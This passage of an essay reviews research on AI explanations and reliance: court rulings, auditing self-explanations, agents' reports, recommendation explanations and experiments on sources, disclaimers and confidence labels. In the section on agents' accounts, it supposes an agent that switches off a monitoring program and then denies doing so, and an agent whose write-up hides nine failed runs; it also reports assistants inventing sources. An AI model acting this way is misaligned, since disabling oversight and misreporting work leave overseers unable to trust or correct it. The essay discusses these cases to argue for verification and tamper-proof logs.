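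The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. This is plausible when a court has made the effort to explain itself. But with a language model, a court can produce a courteous explanation for every ruling with almost no effort, including rulings that nobody has reviewed. The explanation would then be little evidence of how carefully the court had treated the case.

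Whether a drop in appeals is good depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose two courts each rule against 100 people, and 20 of the rulings in each court are wrong. Without explanations, 60 people appeal in each court, including 12 of those with a wrong ruling. Both courts then introduce explanations, and appeals fall to 40 in each. In the first court, the explanations discourage everyone equally, so only 8 of the 20 people with a wrong ruling appeal. In the second, people learn the actual grounds for their rulings and can judge their chances better, so 16 of the 20 with a wrong ruling appeal, along with 24 of the 80 with a correct one. Both courts hear 20 fewer appeals, but the second reviews twice as many wrong rulings as the first.

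The study can't show which of these courts is more realistic, because it measured intentions after an imagined ruling. An experiment could settle this by giving people case files with right and wrong rulings and recording which rulings they would appeal. Evidence from real cases is also missing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

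An appeal can have value beyond correcting errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, find that utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of fair procedure give different reasons to value contesting a decision. A utilitarian could welcome fewer hopeless appeals, because they cost money and delay other cases. Someone who thinks people have a right to challenge how a court treats them would object if a misleading explanation led a person not to appeal, even if the appeal would have failed. On a relational view, it would also matter whether the court was answering the person or just managing their disappointment.

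Appeals also give a court information about its mistakes. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI decisions about allocating resources. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor. People who benefit from a decision therefore have less reason to look for faults in it, and a court depends largely on the losing side to point them out. If explanations make the losers more content whether or not the ruling was right, the court needs another way to find its errors, such as reviewing a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed.

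### Explanations as leads in an audit

Auditors and developers can treat a self-explanation as a suggestion about where to look and test it, rather than accept it as a record of how the model reached its answer. For fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, Herrewijnen and colleagues consider explanations insufficient without stronger guarantees of reliability and monitoring.

An auditor investigating Marta's refusal would first recover exactly what the assistant received, including the office's instructions and every document in her file. Otherwise, the auditor might rerun the question without the accountant's note and never reproduce the refusal. The full file shows both a bed and the accountant's note, so the auditor can prepare four versions of the case, with and without each, and use the results to distinguish several possible causes.

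| In the file | Only the note matters | Only the bed matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and note | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Note only | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Bed only | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Neither | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Removing both items is the only way to tell whether either one is enough on its own or neither matters. Running each of the four versions 30 times, to allow for chance, takes 120 runs.

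The work grows quickly with the number of possible causes. Ten items that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions, which take 30,720 runs at 30 runs each. A good lead helps the auditor decide which combinations to test first, but a misleading one wastes effort and, worse, the auditor may stop after confirming it. If either the bed or the note is enough on its own, an auditor who removes the note and tests only the bed will find that the bed matters, and may never learn that the note does too.

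An explanation that admits something improper also needs testing. If the assistant says it relied on the accountant's note, the admission deserves attention. But models can report influences that made no difference, as one model in Karvonen and colleagues' study often did.

Developers can use the same approach to find a false rule. Suppose the assistant explains a refusal by saying that self-employed people may never deduct a room at home. The developer needs a case where this rule and the real one lead to different answers, such as a self-employed person whose room has no private use. If the assistant refuses that deduction too, but allows it when the developer changes only the person's employment status, the model is probably treating self-employed people differently. The developer can then look for the source in the training data or the documents that the assistant consults. If the assistant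 allows the deduction for the self-employed person, the false rule may have appeared only in the explanation, and the developer would need to fix how the assistant explains its answers instead.

An auditor who can't rerun the model can still find leads in past decisions. The auditor can collect every case in which the office cited private use and look for people with similar rooms whose claims it allowed. Different outcomes don't prove discrimination, because the cases may differ in other ways, but they show which decisions the office needs to justify. The comparison also tests whether the office has kept its commitment to apply its stated reasons consistently.

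### Agents' accounts of their own work

Some models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other software, and then reporting what they did. Part of such a report is easier to check than a model's reason for an answer. If an agent writes that it ran a test and the test passed, a log of its commands and their output can confirm or refute this. But the log may not show why the agent chose that test, or whether it ignored a more demanding one.

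A research write-up needs a closer check, because it can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. Suppose a company asks an agent to find a faster way to train a model, and the agent reports that its method cuts training time by a fifth. The log may show one run that was that much faster, but also nine runs the write-up leaves out, none of which showed any improvement. The company should look for failed runs like these and rerun the decisive experiment, preferably on data the agent has not used.

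An agent's account can also be wrong about a simple fact. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring program that is slowing it down, then denies this when an investigator asks. The denial wouldn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, since the text it was working from might no longer have included that step. But an investigator who believed the agent would drop the matter either way. Companies therefore need records of what their agents do, stored where the agents can't change or delete them.

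## What assistants show their users, and what follows

Unlike auditors, most people who use an assistant have only what its maker chooses to display.

### What the companies display and promise

The main assistants usually support an answer with some details and give more reasons when a user asks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models can also show a reasoning summary. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini commonly add links to sources. Only the links lead to text that the model did not write, so a reader can use them to check the answer independently. But the paper also cites studies in which assistants misrepresented their sources or made them up.

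The companies that make assistants have published some of the best evidence against taking a model's account of itself literally, including Anthropic's research on how Claude adds numbers and on hints planted in prompts. Someone reading an assistant's answer about tax or medicine is unlikely to have seen that research.

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness here means helping people pursue what matters to them, which is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful. Anthropic also guides its models with written principles, which it calls a constitution.

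Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two values that bear directly on explanations. The first, honesty and transparency, requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. The second, supporting human agency, means helping people understand their situation and make their own choices.

A model can describe its own computation truthfully only as far as it has access to that computation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was false, but Claude may have had no truer account to give. An assistant can still be careful about what it claims to explain. It can tell Marta that the rule on private use supports refusing this deduction, which she can check by looking up the law. If it says it refused because of the bed, it is making a claim about its own computation, which she can't check and the assistant may not be able to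 either. Supporting her agency would also mean telling her which facts could change the answer, such as whether she has another place of work.

These values are aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec "a north star" and describe tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the October version, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The update therefore gives little reason to expect more reliable explanations than those in the experiments.

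### When the provider wants a yes

Companies also have their own interests. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A disclaimer under every answer can serve that goal even if no reader acts on it.

The interests of provider and reader can diverge further when the provider earns money if the reader says yes. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) asked 759 Americans how willing they were to watch recommended films. One group saw no explanation, another saw a generic one by GPT-4 Turbo that praised the film, and a third saw one that linked the film to others the participant had already seen. One of these linked explanations compared the contest in *Ready Player One* with the one in *The Hunger Games*.

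On a seven-point scale, willingness to watch averaged 4.61 without an explanation, 4.36 with a generic one and 4.85 with one based on the viewing history. The drop with generic explanations is uncertain because it was not significant in an analysis that accounted for each person giving several ratings.

Explanations based on viewing history also scored highest on a combined measure of people's trust, their understanding of what the recommendation was based on, and their ability to give feedback on it. But the prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo the film and told it to highlight how the film appealed to someone with that history. The history recorded only what people had watched, not what they had liked, so the model could have recommended a film because it resembled one the viewer hated. Feng and colleagues warn that such explanations can misrepresent people's preferences and eventually erode trust.

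One participant said in an interview that he could tell from the explanations that the films weren't for him. The explanations helped him, but they would count as a failure if success meant making him want to watch the films.

Models can also make a recommendation look personal when it isn't. Oshchepkov and Tommasel, in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, included a program that simply recommended the most popular songs or films. A fixed template gave the true reason, that the item was popular. For songs, a language model judge rated this template 1.01 out of 5 for transparency, and rated explanations in which a model had related the same songs to the user's profile 3.40 to 3.71. The judge's input included the user's profile and the explanation, but not how the program had chosen the song. Human readers usually lack this information too, though the study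 did not test human readers.

Choosing explanations by how well they persuade does little harm when the product is a film. Wanting to watch a film is part of what makes it a good choice, and a viewer can switch it off after ten minutes. But an investor's wish to buy a fund isn't evidence that it suits her, and she may not discover the mistake for years. If her bank chooses explanations by how many customers buy, it will favour those that also persuade customers who shouldn't. A health assistant has the same problem if its maker judges explanations by user satisfaction, because some of the best explanations would disappoint users, such as one that shows why a supplement is useless.

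### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictitious assistant called Theta got four right and four wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last two columns of the table average the results for right and wrong answers.

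| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 0.97 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 1.07 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 1.32 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 1.37 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Sources also added about 20 seconds per question. Even with sources, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

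Reading the sources seems to have helped. People who opened at least one link rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they left the links unopened and about 20% when the answer had no links. They also spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. However, people who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. All the links also led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, which users can't count on.

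Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. By contrast, about 95% of the 1,000 American users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they verified some chatbot answers. Both can be true, since someone who checks an occasional answer may ignore the links under the rest.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrongly said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with such a contradiction, compared with 83% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation. The time people took did not differ significantly. But only three explanations contained contradictions, all of them for wrong answers, so the study can't show whether people would also reject right answers that came with contradictory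 reasons.

In a smaller study by the same team, asking an assistant for more explanation rarely changed people's answers. The team watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Sources were more useful. People answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked a source.

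### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other changes on 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with highlights on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out.

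The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Resisting bad advice means not switching to it, even if the first answer was also wrong.

| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

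Highlighting helped people resist bad advice, and so did leaving out the answer, but in both cases people also followed less of the good advice. That drop was not significant, and neither change significantly improved appropriate reliance overall. The disclaimer was the only change with which people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. Bo and colleagues report a significant improvement in the ratio of good to bad advice followed (p = 0.04), but this was one of 12 such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The share of questions that people finally got right did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the three changes.

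None of the changes improved appropriate reliance on the advice about the jars. When the advice left out the final number, the share of good advice that had any influence fell from 91% to 67%. The researchers suggest that people didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

The disclaimer took hardly any extra time, while highlighting took significantly longer and made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Leaving out the answer took the most time, and on the jars it nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. However, each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

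### Confidence labels, timing and stated limits

Warren and colleagues' experiment was much larger but did not measure reliance. Each of 5,151 American users saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with a confidence label or percentage, source icons, source icons plus confident or doubtful wording, or none of these.

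On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers at 3.63. They rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The confidence levels did not depend on whether the answer was right, yet they influenced people about as much as correctness did. Differences between the kinds of confidence indicator were small, and the indicators no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was right.

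A confidence label could improve reliance if it were usually high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but this experiment can't show by how much. It also can't show how much time the label would add, because everyone had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. Users also need to know what the label means. Some of the eight people the team interviewed took a confidence of 85% as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

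Assistants can also vary when they show their reasoning. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave 68 people answers to factual questions, with the reasoning shown at once, after a delay that grew with its length, or only on request. The three groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers respectively, and the differences were not significant. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

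The wording of the reasoning affected acceptance more than flaws in it did. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt. Flaws in the reasoning lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%, but that did not necessarily improve people's decisions. In the paper's example, the reasoning wrongly places Miami in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is right, so a reader who rejects it because of the flaw makes the wrong decision.

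*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) found that telling people about a system's limits in advance had little effect on how well their trust matched its performance. In the study, 418 people in the UK rated their trust in the verdicts of an image-recognition program, not a language model, on 15 skin lesions. One group first learned that rotating or blurring a picture could change the verdict. How well this group's trust in individual verdicts matched the program's performance differed from the group given the least information on only three of six measures, and did not differ significantly from the group shown ordinary examples. Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Because the study measured trust and not decisions, it doesn't show whether the warning helped people judge when to rely on the program.

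A different approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint performance of people and AI. But in the skin study by Xu and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Bo and colleagues had all their participants answer first, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of doing so, though answering first may have made people more careful in every group. Deciding first takes as much time as answering the question without help. That is reasonable for a doctor reading a scan, but Marta consulted the assistant because she had no answer of her own.

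### Weighing the good against the harm

Explanations help most when readers can test them. The clearest example is Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, where short comments on every option let readers compare the options. Experts can benefit too. The radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step explanations, and written explanations may have improved the primary care physicians' calibration. People can also use an explanation to see which rule or fact to dispute.

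The main harm is that people accept more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this harm with the benefit of accepting more right ones. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and people responded to it as they did to Theta, adding explanations to 1,000 answers would lead people to accept about 105 more right answers (950 × 11.0%) and about two more wrong ones (50 × 4.6%). The explanations would do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer were more than about 45 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is unlikely for a trivia question but possible for a drug dose.

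This calculation probably overstates the benefit, because people who trust an assistant may accept nearly all of its right answers anyway. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants using ChatGPT accepted 33 of its 34 right answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. More persuasive explanations could have prevented at most one of these ten mistakes, because the other nine were wrong answers that participants accepted. For such users, showing sources is more promising than giving a longer argument.

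Cases of false reassurance are harder to count, because people may never learn that they should have asked a doctor or appealed a decision. In the court study, explanations made people less inclined to appeal, but the rulings were imaginary. There is also little evidence that assistants gain unearned authority by sounding thoughtful.

All the measured effects of sources, disclaimers, highlighting, labels and timing come from experiments with prepared questions. None of these studies followed people using their own assistant on matters that affected them. Warren and colleagues' survey covers ordinary use, but it relies on what people remember and are willing to report. The film study measured willingness to watch, not what people later watched or enjoyed.

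Trials in schools have measured learning, but they tested whole tutors and not just their explanations. The New York lawyers who cited invented cases in a court filing show that trusting a chatbot's assurances can cause harm, but one incident doesn't show how often this happens. Designers can therefore use the experiments to decide what to try, but a company would still need to test each display with its own users and count the wrong answers they accept.

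### One wrong dose, three readers

In one version of Warren and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot recommended starting labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, at 500 mg twice daily, with some patients needing up to 7,400 mg a day. The correct version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily and a maximum of 2,400 mg a day. Suppose a patient, a physician and a pharmacy student all receive the wrong answer.

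The patient doesn't know what a normal dose is, so extra detail mainly makes the answer seem thorough. If 100 patients behaved like Kim and colleagues' participants, about 83 would accept the wrong dose with an explanation, 77 with an explanation and sources, and 68 with sources alone. The real numbers would differ for a medical question, but the order agrees with Xu and colleagues' study, in which lay people's accuracy fell most with written explanations when the AI was wrong.

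The evidence therefore supports giving the patient a short answer with a reliable source and no argument for the dose. Since most people don't open links, the assistant should probably display the relevant passage from the official drug information beside its answer. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred such excerpts, although the experiment didn't test them. The patient would then see 100 mg next to the assistant's 500 mg and could ask a pharmacist before taking anything. General advice to consult a professional helps less in spotting the error, because in the experiment it appeared under both the right and the wrong dose.

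The detail that misleads the patient can help the physician notice an error. A dose of 500 mg twice daily, or 1,000 mg a day, is within the range some patients need, so a busy physician might not question it. But 7,400 mg a day is about three times the correct maximum, which should make her doubt the whole answer. The assistant should show her the full dosing range, the reasons for it, and the source.

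Writing down a starting dose before she sees the assistant's would also help her. Step-by-step explanations were no better than short answers at helping the radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Her own dose and the source would give her two independent checks. The extra time is easier to justify for a new prescription than for a routine renewal.

The student has to remember the dose without the assistant. Kumar and colleagues' results favour letting him try first before showing him an explanation, but here he would learn the wrong number from it. Breaking the explanation into steps would not help much, because a starting dose is a fact to look up and he can't find the mistake by checking the logic. Having a textbook available is not enough either, since the learners in Li and colleagues' study had one and still rarely reported planted errors.

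After he has made his attempt, the teaching software should therefore show him the dose from a checked reference and ask him to compare it with the assistant's answer. Once he has found the discrepancy, an explanation of why treatment starts at a low dose can help him remember the right dose.
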